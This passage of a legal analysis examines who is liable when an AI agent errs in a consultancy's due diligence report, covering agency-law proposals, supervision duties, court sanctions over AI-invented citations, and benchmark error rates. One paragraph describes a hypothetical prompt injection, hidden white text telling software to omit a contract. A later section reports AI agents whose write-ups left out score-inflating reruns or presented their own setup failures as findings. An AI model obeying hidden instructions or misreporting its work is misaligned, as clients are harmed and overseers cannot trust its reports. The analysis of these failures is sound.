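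Yao calls it a computational frolic when an AI agent abandons its assigned goal altogether. The user's liability then ends, as an employer's would, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective product. In a third group of cases, a human follows an AI system's advice. Yao compares this person to a professional who consults a specialist and must question what the specialist says. The developer shares the blame if its product hid how uncertain the advice was. A court would read the log of instructions, searches and tool calls to decide which kind of case it was dealing with.

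Most of version B belongs in the third group, because the manager sent the AI agent's draft to the client. Copying the seller's summary was a poor way of doing the assigned work, so it was not a frolic. The manager would have to explain why ten minutes was enough.

Yao's contractor comparison is less convincing. Unlike a contractor, an AI agent has no business of its own and no profit to cover its mistakes. The developer has both, but it charges only a few dollars a task, which hardly accounts for the risk of a £2 million error. Strict product liability would not help the client much either, since it generally covers injury and property damage rather than investment losses.

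Lior and Yao also disagree about unauthorised steps. Lior would hold the principal liable for anything an AI system does in pursuit of its task, which in Lior's view covers everything it does. Yao would release the user from liability for some unauthorised steps. Lior's rule is simpler for the victim. An outsider who has lost money cannot easily find out what the user told the AI agent to do, and should not have to prove it before knowing whom to sue.

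### Who controls an AI agent

All these proposals assume that liability will fall on someone who can do something about the errors. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual methods of managing a legal agent (rewards for good work, monitoring and penalties) will work with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale that no human worker approaches. A manager who asks a junior why a folder went unopened will usually get an explanation of some use, but has little way of knowing whether an AI agent's explanation describes what actually happened.

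This weakens the prevention argument for extending the doctrine but does not defeat it. A consultancy that cannot correct how an AI agent reads contracts can still keep it off that work, have a person do it, or charge more and insure. Kolt also includes liability among the principles that new rules should serve. The argument from risk and profit is unaffected, because a firm that earns fees from work it cannot fully monitor still creates a risk for its clients.

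Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, raises a different problem. An AI agent supposedly acts for its user, but its developer has a persistent, extensive and partly hidden influence over what it does. Lee calls developers shadow principals and argues that current agency law has no adequate way to deal with them. For example, a developer might release an overnight update that makes a consultancy's agent open fewer files per task to save computing costs. The agent's reports would get worse even though the consultancy had not changed its instructions.

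Lee's point makes it hard to apply the employment tests directly to AI agents. Under the American test, an employer controls the manner and means of the work. The consultancy decides which company the AI agent investigates and what the report should cover, but the developer's training largely determines how the agent reads a contract. Applied strictly, the test might make the developer look more like the employer than the consultancy does, even though the consultancy sold the report and the developer has never heard of the client. English courts would have less difficulty, since they give control less weight.

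Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it. One possible adaptation is Lior's joint liability, under which the client can be compensated without first working out who caused what. The consultancy and the developer can dispute that afterwards, though the dispute will take longer if more companies supplied parts of the AI agent.

### Would it have been negligent if a human had done it?

Any extension of vicarious liability that still requires a tort needs a way to tell careless errors from excusable ones. Huberman proposes asking whether the same conduct by a person would have been negligent. This test works well enough for running a stop sign but is harder to apply to research.

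One problem is deciding which person to compare the AI agent with. The fairest comparison is probably with the person the client was entitled to expect for £40,000, given a normal amount of time. That standard stays the same whether a person or an agent does the reading. An agent may finish in minutes a review that takes a professional days, but it would be absurd to ask what a careful analyst could have done in minutes, because the consultancy could then lower the standard by choosing a faster tool. Comparing the agent with a first-week trainee doesn't seem right either.

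But an AI agent's abilities do not match any one person's. A careful junior might have missed the scanned contract with the misleading name, so the human comparison would excuse the AI agent as well. Yet software that can open every file and read scanned images might have found it in seconds. A client could reasonably complain that the consultancy advertised these abilities and then asked a court to ignore them. Huberman mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott that, where machines are safer than people, the law should hold people to the standard of a "reasonable robot". A court could similarly compare an AI agent with other competent AI agents. The standard would then rise with each new generation of products, and the parties would need technical experts to prove what it is, which is the expense that Huberman wanted to avoid.

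Errors that no human would make are often easy to judge by comparison with a competent analyst. An AI agent that invents a contract that isn't in the data room fails the comparison, because no competent analyst would do so. The same is true of an agent that follows a short trade article over signed certificates, as the models in the *DRNOISE* experiment often did. Showing that the agent makes fewer errors than people overall does not help the deployer, because an employer is liable even when a good employee is careless on a single day.

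Comparing an AI agent with a person does not work when the cause of the error could not have affected a person. Suppose the seller hides a line of white text on a white page, where no human reader would see it, telling any software that reads the file to leave out the supply contract. A person who somehow read the line would have become very suspicious of the seller, and a person who saw only the visible page would have read the contract and reported it. Both comparisons make the agent's conduct look bad, but neither addresses its weakness to hidden instructions, which caused the error. Assessing that weakness means examining how the developer designed the product and how the consultancy tested it.

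In a related objection, Ayres and Balkin argue that a court hearing a defamation case should not compare a language model to a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to investigate before they publish and language models only generate text in response to prompts. They prefer to compare the model to a badly designed product. Their objection is somewhat weaker now than when they wrote in 2024, since an AI agent that opens files and searches for evidence does something much closer to investigating. The product comparison still has an advantage with strange errors, because a court can ask whether a safer design was available without having to imagine a human making the same mistake.

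Fault is also harder to detect in a data room than on a road. Anyone can see that a car did not stop, but a report that omits a contract looks the same whether the AI agent ignored the file or searched thoroughly and still missed it. The court would need the agent's log to tell which happened. If the consultancy has kept the log, it may be better evidence than a junior's memory of what they read eight months ago. Without the log, the client will struggle to prove that a human would have done better.

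### Reaching the firm directly

Courts have so far not created a new form of vicarious liability for AI agents. They have mostly treated what an AI system produces as the deployer's own. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that passengers could claim bereavement fares after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its legal agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found this remarkable, because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

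*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and the tribunal had little reason to consider whether a careful deployer would be liable. It still shows how a claimant can avoid the personhood problem. The tribunal held the airline liable for its own negligent misrepresentation, so it did not need to find that the chatbot had committed a tort.

The UK statement takes a similar approach to chatbots. In Slaughter and May's summary, a court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a business's website as made by or for the business. In assessing negligence, the court should look at decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than at the false statement itself. Someone who merely passes on AI output, labelled as such, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The consultancy could hardly rely on that exception, because it put its own name on the report and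 charged £40,000 for it.

A Munich court's June 2026 ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, also concerned the company's own responsibility for what its system produces. Unlike people reading a search page, the consultancy's client commissioned the report, which makes it easier to treat the contents as the firm's own.

Legislatures can also stop defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars this argument for defendants who developed, modified or used the system. Yao notes that the law leaves open how to divide responsibility between users and developers. The law also does not create a new claim, so a client in California would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss against the consultancy. The consultancy could still argue that it had been careful or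 that the loss was unforeseeable.

The UK statement predicts that English courts will reach much the same result without a statute, because a deployer or developer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. IMDA's discussion paper, published in Singapore in May 2026, also relies mainly on existing law. It has no legal force, but Singapore's courts often draw on English decisions, so the two documents may influence the same judges.

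### Version B

The consultancy is not vicariously liable for the AI agent that missed the supply contract, but it may be vicariously liable for the manager who skimmed the draft. The client has to show that a ten-minute review was careless, that a proper check would have caught the omission, and that the manager personally owed the client a duty. The last point is as uncertain as it was for the junior in version A.

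Now suppose the manager took all reasonable care. They spent two days on the draft, compared every figure with its source and questioned the AI agent about the major customers, but still missed the omission. The table shows the outcome for the two errors described earlier, assuming that a human who read the files would owe the client a duty.

| Rule | The contract was in "Material contracts" and the reader copied the seller's summary | The contract was a scanned image under a misleading name |
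|---|---|---|
| Existing law, human junior | Vicariously liable | Not vicariously liable |
| Existing law, AI agent | Not vicariously liable | Not vicariously liable |
| Huberman's extension, AI agent | Vicariously liable | Probably not vicariously liable |
| Lior's strict liability, AI agent | Liable | Liable |

In the first column, the consultancy escapes vicarious liability for an error that was plainly careless by human standards, because it replaced the junior with an AI agent. Huberman's extension would close only this gap, if a court were willing to pretend that software can owe duties. Lior's would close it and add liability for the second error. A judge in England would have to go against both the UK statement and the Supreme Court's judgment in *BXB* to adopt either extension.

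If the consultancy's manager was careful, the client therefore has to look for fault in the consultancy itself. The client could ask why the consultancy chose this AI agent, whether anyone had tested it on a data room with a misleading summary, and who decided that the agent did not need to open every contract.

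## The duty to supervise, and what courts now require of the person in charge

The client in version B is relying on the duty to supervise when it asks why the consultancy chose this AI agent and who checked its draft. Because this duty concerns the firm's own carelessness, the client has to show how the firm ran the job: whether anyone had tested the agent, what the manager read in those ten minutes, and what the firm's policy required. The client doesn't have to show that the agent committed a tort.

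In version A, the duty to supervise often adds little, because the consultancy is already liable for a junior's carelessness. The duty matters more when the junior did nothing wrong. A firm that gives a first-week trainee one afternoon to work through 400 files may have been careless even if the trainee did as well as any trainee could.

### Five steps and where they come from

No single rule lists everything a supervisor must do, but the main American ones add up to five steps:

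- Choose someone competent. The consultancy should know whether the junior can read a supply contract.
- Give them a task that suits them. Someone who can summarise leases may not be ready to judge which contracts support the price.
- Instruct them. "Review the contracts" is a worse instruction than "open every contract worth over £50,000 a year and note when it ends".
- Check the work, more closely where an error would cost more or the worker has less of a track record.
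- Correct what goes wrong, which includes warning the client if the report has already gone out.

Under section 7.05 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, a principal is liable to a third party if its negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent caused the third party harm. Many American courts also require the employee to have committed a tort, which would leave the client in version B with the same problem as before. The section doesn't fit software well in any case, since a program is not a legal agent. The client would do better to plead ordinary negligence, arguing on much the same facts that the consultancy used a tool carelessly.

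Lawyers have more detailed rules. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adopt with their own changes. According to the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. Direct supervisors have a similar duty towards the lawyers under them. Under New York's version, the degree of supervision required depends on the circumstances, including the worker's experience, the amount of work and the likelihood of ethical problems. English solicitors remain accountable under their own code for work that others do on their behalf.

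States differ on when a supervisor is also responsible for a junior's own violation. California requires that the supervisor knew about the violation in time to limit the damage, while New York requires only that a reasonable supervisor would have known. A California partner who never checks the junior's work may therefore avoid responsibility for the junior's violation, but has still breached the duty to make reasonable efforts.

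Rule 5.3 sets similar duties for work by nonlawyers, such as paralegals. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, and an official comment extends the rule to outside services such as online document storage. The same reasoning could easily extend to an AI agent, and the ABA's ethics committee applied both rules to generative AI in 2024.

In finance, the auditing standard AS 1201 requires the partner in charge of auditing a company listed in the United States to tell team members what they are responsible for, have them report significant problems, and review their work. How closely the partner must supervise depends on the risk of a material misstatement, the kind of work, and each person's knowledge and skill. FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, focuses more on the firm's system of supervision. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to write down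 its supervisory procedures, assign every registered employee to a supervisor, review correspondence and transactions, and inspect its own business.

Management consultancies have no equivalent rulebook. Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with invented references, but no court examined how the work was supervised. A judge in the client's case would have to decide what reasonable supervision of a due diligence report involves, and could borrow from these professions' rules.

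### Discipline, sanctions and damages

A regulator can discipline a lawyer who breaks a professional rule, by reprimanding them or even barring them from practice. A judge can also sanction a lawyer for their conduct in a case. If the sanction is financial, the money usually goes to the court, a public fund or the opponent whose time the lawyer wasted. None of this compensates the lawyer's own client, who has to sue for damages and prove that the lawyer's carelessness caused a loss.

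Nicole Hyland, a legal ethics lawyer, told the ABA Journal that a client suing over a lost case must show that it would have won if the firm had not been negligent. Giving the work to a less senior lawyer does not by itself prove negligence. Under the introduction to the Model Rules, breaking a rule does not automatically create a claim, though a court may treat it as evidence of carelessness.

A judge can therefore fine a lawyer for one invented citation, even if it affected nothing. The consultancy's client would have to prove that poor supervision caused its loss, and could fail to do so however appalling the supervision was. Nearly all the recent AI cases are about sanctions, so they are good evidence of what judges expect from the person in charge but weaker evidence of what a client would recover.

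### Hill v. Workday

Lawyers who get into trouble over invented citations have usually written or signed the document themselves. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), however, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California sanctioned a lawyer mainly for failing to oversee a colleague. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes such a sanction as apparently rare.

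Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer at the software company Workday, sued the company for discrimination. In July 2025 the two sides filed a joint letter about a dispute over the exchange of evidence. Hill's part of the letter cited a case that does not exist and misdescribed a real one. Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer at the Webb Law Group, had drafted and signed it. The signature block also listed Lenden Webb, the firm's owner, as Hill's lawyer, though he had neither drafted nor signed it.

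The court's first order in the case, *Hill v. Workday* (2025), explains how the citation got through. The firm had recently obtained CoCounsel, an AI research tool on the legal database Westlaw, and Cervantes was using it for the first time. She asked a paralegal to check the citations, but the paralegal missed one and Cervantes did not check it herself. She first suggested that a copying feature had failed. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang found this improbable because the names, docket number, date and court did not match one another, and he called the result a "Frankensteinian legal citation". He saw no need to determine its source, since any check would have exposed it, and thought the failure to check was worse because the tool was new to her and the firm. He gave some weight to her being fairly junior, admonished her and ordered her to take four hours of training.

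Webb did not answer the judge's first questions or attend the hearing. He later explained that he had not researched or drafted the letter, so he did not think the questions were meant for him. He also missed a September order because his firm had closed the file and stopped monitoring the case. Kang accepted these explanations for the delay, so the remaining issue was Webb's supervision.

Webb admitted that he had not read the letter, checked it or supervised Cervantes's use of the tool. He trusted her because he had trained her and worked with her for seven years. He had also read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the program could hallucinate. Neither his trust in Cervantes nor the representative's assurance excused him. Her record over those seven years was good evidence of how she worked with research tools she knew,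 but very little evidence of how she would work with a tool she had never used before.

In his order of 28 April 2026, Kang wrote that supervising lawyers should, at a minimum, read and understand everything the team files and check that the citations are accurate. Lawyers who neither draft nor sign a defective document still fail in their duty if they remain on the record and do not question it. Kang described the duty to check filings as "nondelegable to other attorneys or to technology".

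Kang seems to mean something stricter than the English judges did in *Woodland*, where the education authority could still leave the swimming lesson to a contractor. He apparently wants the lawyer in charge to do some of the checking personally. Webb had introduced citation-checking software, weekly training and a requirement that staff read every cited case, and had taken ten employees to a legal technology conference. Kang gave him credit for this but was still concerned that Webb had described no new procedure for checking the briefs filed under his own name.

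This is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires only reasonable efforts. Kang accepted that delegation is often appropriate but did not explain how much of the checking a partner with thirty associates may delegate. Webb's firm was small, so the question did not arise.

Kang could not base the order on Rule 11, the federal rule that judges usually apply to fake citations, because it exempts disputes over the exchange of evidence. He relied instead on the court's inherent powers and its local rules, which require lawyers to follow California's professional rules, including Rule 5.1. On that basis, he sanctioned a failure to supervise, which would normally be a matter for the state bar.

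Webb had called the citation a single, isolated event. Kang answered that many bad acts are worse than one, but that this does not excuse the one. He added that courts could not cope if fake citations became common. He ordered Webb to pay $1,001 personally, without help from the firm. California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the state bar, which may explain the amount. Webb also had to take four hours of training, half on supervising junior staff and half on using AI, and to circulate the orders and the course materials within the firm.

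### A supervisor who could not use the tool

Unlike Webb, who never read the letter, the supervisor in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (Kevins, 2026) had carried out some review. The case, before a New York trial judge, concerned a house that collapsed during building work. The architect's lawyers filed a brief containing two non-existent cases, an invented quotation and two real cases that did not support the argument. Their associate, who had qualified 14 months earlier, had copied much of the brief from another lawyer's brief in an unrelated dispute, where a judge had already criticised the non-existent cases.

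The associate denied using AI and said she had found the old brief on Westlaw, but Kevins was not convinced. The supervising lawyer said nothing in his review had suggested a problem, and the firm's handbook had rules on AI. But the firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw, and he told Kevins he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". Kevins held that the supervising lawyer could not properly supervise an associate's use of a tool he could not use himself.

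That reasoning goes further than the case required. Anyone could have found that the two cases did not exist by looking them up, without knowing anything about AI. Lucian Pera, another lawyer in the ABA Journal article, recalls an early boss who went to the law library and pulled every case to check associates' work. Kevins's point is more useful for errors that looking up a citation would not reveal. A manager who knows that AI agents sometimes rely on a seller's summary has a reason to open the underlying contracts.

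Kevins also criticised how the supervisor and a senior colleague responded after the other side complained. They revised the associate's letter to the court, which apologised for "citation inaccuracies" but did not admit that cases were invented or explain how they came to be cited. The handbook covered the use of AI, but not copying from somebody else's brief that might contain AI errors.

### A supervisor who never saw the draft

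In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), heard in the US District Court for the District of Wyoming, a family's lawyers filed a motion citing nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The lawyer who drafted it had uploaded it to his firm's own AI platform with requests such as "add more case law". He filed it with the electronic signatures of his supervisor and a local lawyer, neither of whom had received a copy beforehand.

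The judge, Kelly Rankin, found the supervisor's trust in an experienced colleague understandable but no defence, because a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have read it and made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The supervisor and the local lawyer could have noticed, if they had looked, that the invented cases had no page references or full dates. Rankin thought that some inquiry might have made theirs a closer case, which leaves more room for a partial check than Kang's minimum does. Rankin fined each of them $1,000.

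Under Rule 11, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. But Rankin took no action against the firms, partly because the drafter's firm, Morgan & Morgan, had trained staff not to use the software in this way. The firm added a notice after the incident that users must verify what the platform produces. The training did not help the supervisor who had signed without reading.

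Other judges have been harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama case discussed by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a large firm had both training and an AI policy. But a partner who led the practice group had not checked the citations in two motions that carried his name. The judge thought a fine would be too weak and instead publicly reprimanded the lawyers responsible and removed them from the case.

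### Ayinde and the people who run the firm

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two English cases together. In one, a homeless man challenged a council's failure to house him temporarily. A trainee barrister drafted his claim and cited five cases that do not exist. The solicitor in charge ran a law centre, where a paralegal handled the correspondence under his supervision.

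The council's solicitor wrote that the cases could not be found. The paralegal repeatedly asked the barrister for copies, and the barrister eventually drafted a reply that treated the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor told the paralegal to send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we".

The judges found the paralegal blameless, because she had passed everything to the right people and done what her supervisor told her. They referred the solicitor to his regulator to consider how he had responded to the council's letters and what he had done to check that the barrister was competent for the work. A senior can therefore be answerable under the duty to supervise even when their own junior did nothing wrong.

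The barrister denied using AI. The judges thought she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases, and they referred her to her regulator as well. She had said that nobody checked her written work during the second half of her training, but her chambers denied supervising her inadequately. The judges also asked the regulator to examine her supervision, including how her chambers had allocated work to her.

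The other case involved no junior. A businessman claiming £89.4 million had researched the law using AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor relied on the results. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. The judges called the solicitor's failure to check them "lamentable" and referred him and his firm to the regulator. The solicitor did not know the cases were fake, but he was responsible for the accuracy of the citations, whoever had found them.

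The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners, including those who do not work on a case themselves, to take practical measures so that everyone in their organisations understands their duties when using AI. In future hearings of this kind, courts can ask whether those leaders have done so. This duty resembles the firm-wide part of Rule 5.1, but the judges thought guidance alone would not be enough.

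| Case | Lawyer who drafted | Supervisor | Firm or law centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hill* | Admonished, four hours' training | $1,001, four hours' training | No separate penalty |
| *Cassata* | $1,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 towards the opponent's legal costs |
| *Wadsworth* | $3,000, removed from the case | $1,000 | No separate penalty |
| *Ayinde* (housing case) | £2,000 towards the council's costs, referred to regulator | Referred to regulator | £2,000 towards the council's costs |

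None of this money went to the lawyers' own clients. In *Cassata* the architect was worse off, because Kevins also struck out the defective brief. If the architect had lost the case as a result, they would have had to bring a separate claim against the law firm to be compensated.

### When the manager uses the AI agent directly

In most of these cases someone other than the senior lawyer used the software, whereas in version B the manager gives the AI agent its task and reads its output directly. The High Court of Justice said that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. Somebody at the consultancy therefore has to supervise the AI agent, but an AI agent differs from a trainee at each of the five steps.

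Choosing an AI agent is easier than choosing an employee in one respect, because a firm can first have it review 300 old data rooms, which it couldn't ask of a job applicant. At the highest price in the *DeepFinance* tests, this would cost about $3,600, not counting the time spent marking the answers. If the agent misses no major contract in 50 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. After 300 tests without a miss, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The test files also need to resemble real ones, including some with misleading summaries and scanned contracts.

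A test result applies only to the version tested. Kevins cites a 2024 Stanford study in which AI research tools from Lexis and Westlaw hallucinated in 17% and 33% of their responses. She acknowledged that the products were constantly improving, so by January 2026 those figures were poor evidence of how often the current versions went wrong. A junior who was careful in March will probably be careful in April, but a consultancy can't assume the same of an AI agent after the kind of overnight update that Lee worries about. The consultancy needs the developer to tell it about changes, and it has to rerun the tests. It can't rely on a sales representative's word instead, as Webb discovered.

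The test results should also determine which tasks the agent does. If it is reliable at extracting end dates but poor at deciding which earnings will last, the consultancy can use it for the dates and have an analyst judge the earnings. Supervisors often learn about a junior's limits by talking to them. The trainee barrister in *Ayinde* told the paralegal that she was still learning and asked whether someone could review her draft reply, a warning her seniors ignored. An AI agent may describe a contract it never opened as confidently as one it read in full, so a manager can't wait for it to express doubt.

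In an earlier tax case, an English tribunal had suggested asking AI tools not to answer when they are unsure. The High Court of Justice did not think this materially reduced the risk of error, and regarded checking against an authoritative source as the critical safeguard.

Clear instructions are still worth giving, partly because they leave a record. In *Wadsworth*, the drafter's requests for more case law became part of the evidence about what had gone wrong. Kang's standing order requires people who use AI in cases before him to keep records, such as their prompts, that can show they complied. A consultancy that told its AI agent to open every contract and compare it with the seller's summary would be in a better position than one that asked for "the key risks", but it would still have to check whether the agent had done so.

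The comparison with a junior can mislead managers about how to check an AI agent's work. A manager normally checks a new analyst closely and relaxes as good reports accumulate. That makes less sense when the same weakness can affect many files. Suppose 80 of the consultancy's 1,000 reports a year come from data rooms that contain a seller's summary, and the AI agent tends to copy such summaries. A manager who checks 20 reports at random has almost a one in five chance of seeing none of the 80. Picking the sample from those 80 would be better, though the reviewer could still miss errors in the reports they check.

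The consultancy could have a second AI agent check the first, which might catch errors, but the person in charge would probably still have the duty to supervise. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction* describes an Arizona case, *Mavy*, in which a lawyer blamed fake citations on a contract lawyer and the junior meant to supervise that person. The judge sanctioned the lawyer because she had signed the brief, though part of the ruling was later set aside on other grounds. Delegating supervision to a colleague did not protect her, so delegating it to software is unlikely to protect the consultancy.

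An AI agent's mistake also takes more work to correct than a junior's. If a junior misses a contract, the manager can explain the mistake and perhaps check the junior's other recent work. But if the agent misses one because it copied a summary, the consultancy has reason to suspect all 80 reports of that kind. It should reopen them, warn clients who have not yet signed, and stop using the agent for this work until the fix passes a new test. A client who lost money after the consultancy had learned of the problem would have a much stronger claim than the client who exposed it.

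### Garfield AI: a named solicitor and a narrow task

English regulators have already approved a law firm in which the solicitor oversees software directly, with no junior in between. Garfield AI, authorised in spring 2025, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Philip Young, a litigation solicitor, founded it with a quantum physicist. Users can work out what a debtor owes them, send a formal demand, start a claim and request judgment if the debtor does not respond, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*.

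The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, made named solicitors responsible for all of Garfield's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. It also looked at how the firm would supervise the system. Garfield cannot suggest case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models, and takes no step without the client's approval. The firm planned to supervise it more closely during the launch, as a manager would a new recruit. The firm must also carry insurance.

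These arrangements cover the task as well as the person in charge. Garfield handles debts of up to £10,000, and the client sees each step before it happens. The consultancy's error cost 200 times that amount, and its client saw only the finished report. The consultancy could easily name a responsible manager too, but that manager would still need enough time and information to do the job.

Garfield is still on the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*, with a licence that covers litigation. Young is its head of legal practice and also heads finance and administration. His responsibility for every output is professional, so a customer who lost money would still need a claim in contract or negligence. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reports that in February 2026 the regulator authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration.

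### The manager's ten minutes

The court cases give the client in version B limited help, because most of them involve invented citations that anyone could have looked up in minutes. The manager could have read every line of the report and checked every source, which is roughly Kang's minimum, and still not noticed the missing supply contract. Reasonable supervision of a due diligence report has to include at least some comparing of the report with the data room.

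If the contract was in the "Material contracts" folder with its end date on the first page, that comparison would probably have caught it, but ten minutes was not enough time to make the comparison. The client then has a good claim that careless supervision caused the loss. If the contract was a scanned image filed as an old office lease, a full day of checking might not have found it. The client would have to argue that the consultancy never tested the AI agent on scanned files, and that testing would have led the consultancy to choose a better agent or have a person open every file. If the consultancy had run those tests, given clear instructions and compared the draft with the data room, it would have met its duty to supervise, and the client could not recover the £2 million on this ground.

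## How many errors a reviewer catches, and at what cost

The duty to supervise protects a client only if checking finds the errors. Researchers have measured errors that a reader can look up, such as invented cases, much more thoroughly than omissions like the missing supply contract.

### How often AI agents get things wrong

On research tasks like the consultancy's, even the best AI agents get about a third wrong. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* covers the core tasks of a financial analyst. On 19 November 2026 the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, was 69.47% accurate and cost $4.83 per test. Models score higher on LegalBench, a large set of legal reasoning tasks that mostly provide the text the model needs. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* lists a best result of 88.56% in October. Due diligence is closer to the finance test because the agent has to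 find the right documents itself.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on its own office work and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and the institute would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. It had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model now usually gets it right the first time. A firm therefore needs an error rate for each kind of work it delegates.

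An average also doesn't show how large the errors are. A wrong postcode and a missing supply contract might each count as one mistake, even if only the missing contract costs the client £2 million. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread of answers and the size of errors on a data-analysis task, and found that the leading model tested did not consistently perform at the level of human experts.

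Reviewing is easier when an AI agent reports what it could not establish. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published three weeks later, gives 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

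Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, so it gave about five wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that also answered 58% correctly but guessed at Astra's rate would give about 25. The test covers what models remember, whereas an AI agent with a data room can look things up, so the consultancy can't apply the figures directly. But they are a reason to test what each model does when a file is missing or unreadable.

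A newer model can also be worse at the task a user needs it for. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but 14 points lower on a question-answering test about software code, where it was more likely to omit key facts. A consultancy that upgraded because of the overall score might have ended up with more omissions.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

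*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested citations in research reports by 14 models. The researchers work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, which itself sells due diligence. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

That measure is strict. A claim failed if the cited page didn't mention it or was unclear about it, and a citation at the end of a passage was treated as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Some of the failures were probably true statements with loosely placed citations. An AI model judged the claims, though the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions.

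Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research product to 94% for Claude with search. The same paper reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were invented. In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that almost every cited paper existed, but that 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. It calls checking only for existence "false comfort". Automated checks can also raise false alarms. The study's first automated check counted temporary database failures as missing papers, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold.

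The share of unsupported citations could range from 6% to 61%, depending on the model, the subject and the strictness of the test. Even 6% is a problem for a manager who only clicks the links, because a working link to a relevant page is very weak evidence that the claim is right.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic. Newer models have since replaced both, so the drop may be smaller now. But due diligence takes many steps, so a consultancy that tests an AI agent only on short jobs could greatly overestimate how reliable its citations are.

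### Reports that oversell their results

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it passes a check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which AI agents had to invent a method for training AI models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that the agents had never seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for slower training under Sol's method and excluded improvements outside the task.

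Both models tested repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Both acknowledged in their transcripts that this would inflate the scores, but Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups contained little that was directly untrue, so a reviewer had to read the logs to find the problem. The researchers ended up checking every result themselves.

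A setup error can have the same effect. In one task that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their papers presented weak negative results as substantive findings.

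Two papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, which made them unusually good reviewers. The consultancy's manager will rarely know the target company that well.

### How well people catch the errors

People tend to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny they would otherwise apply, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem the machine did not flag. The manager in version B made an error of omission, but most of the recent experiments measure errors of commission.

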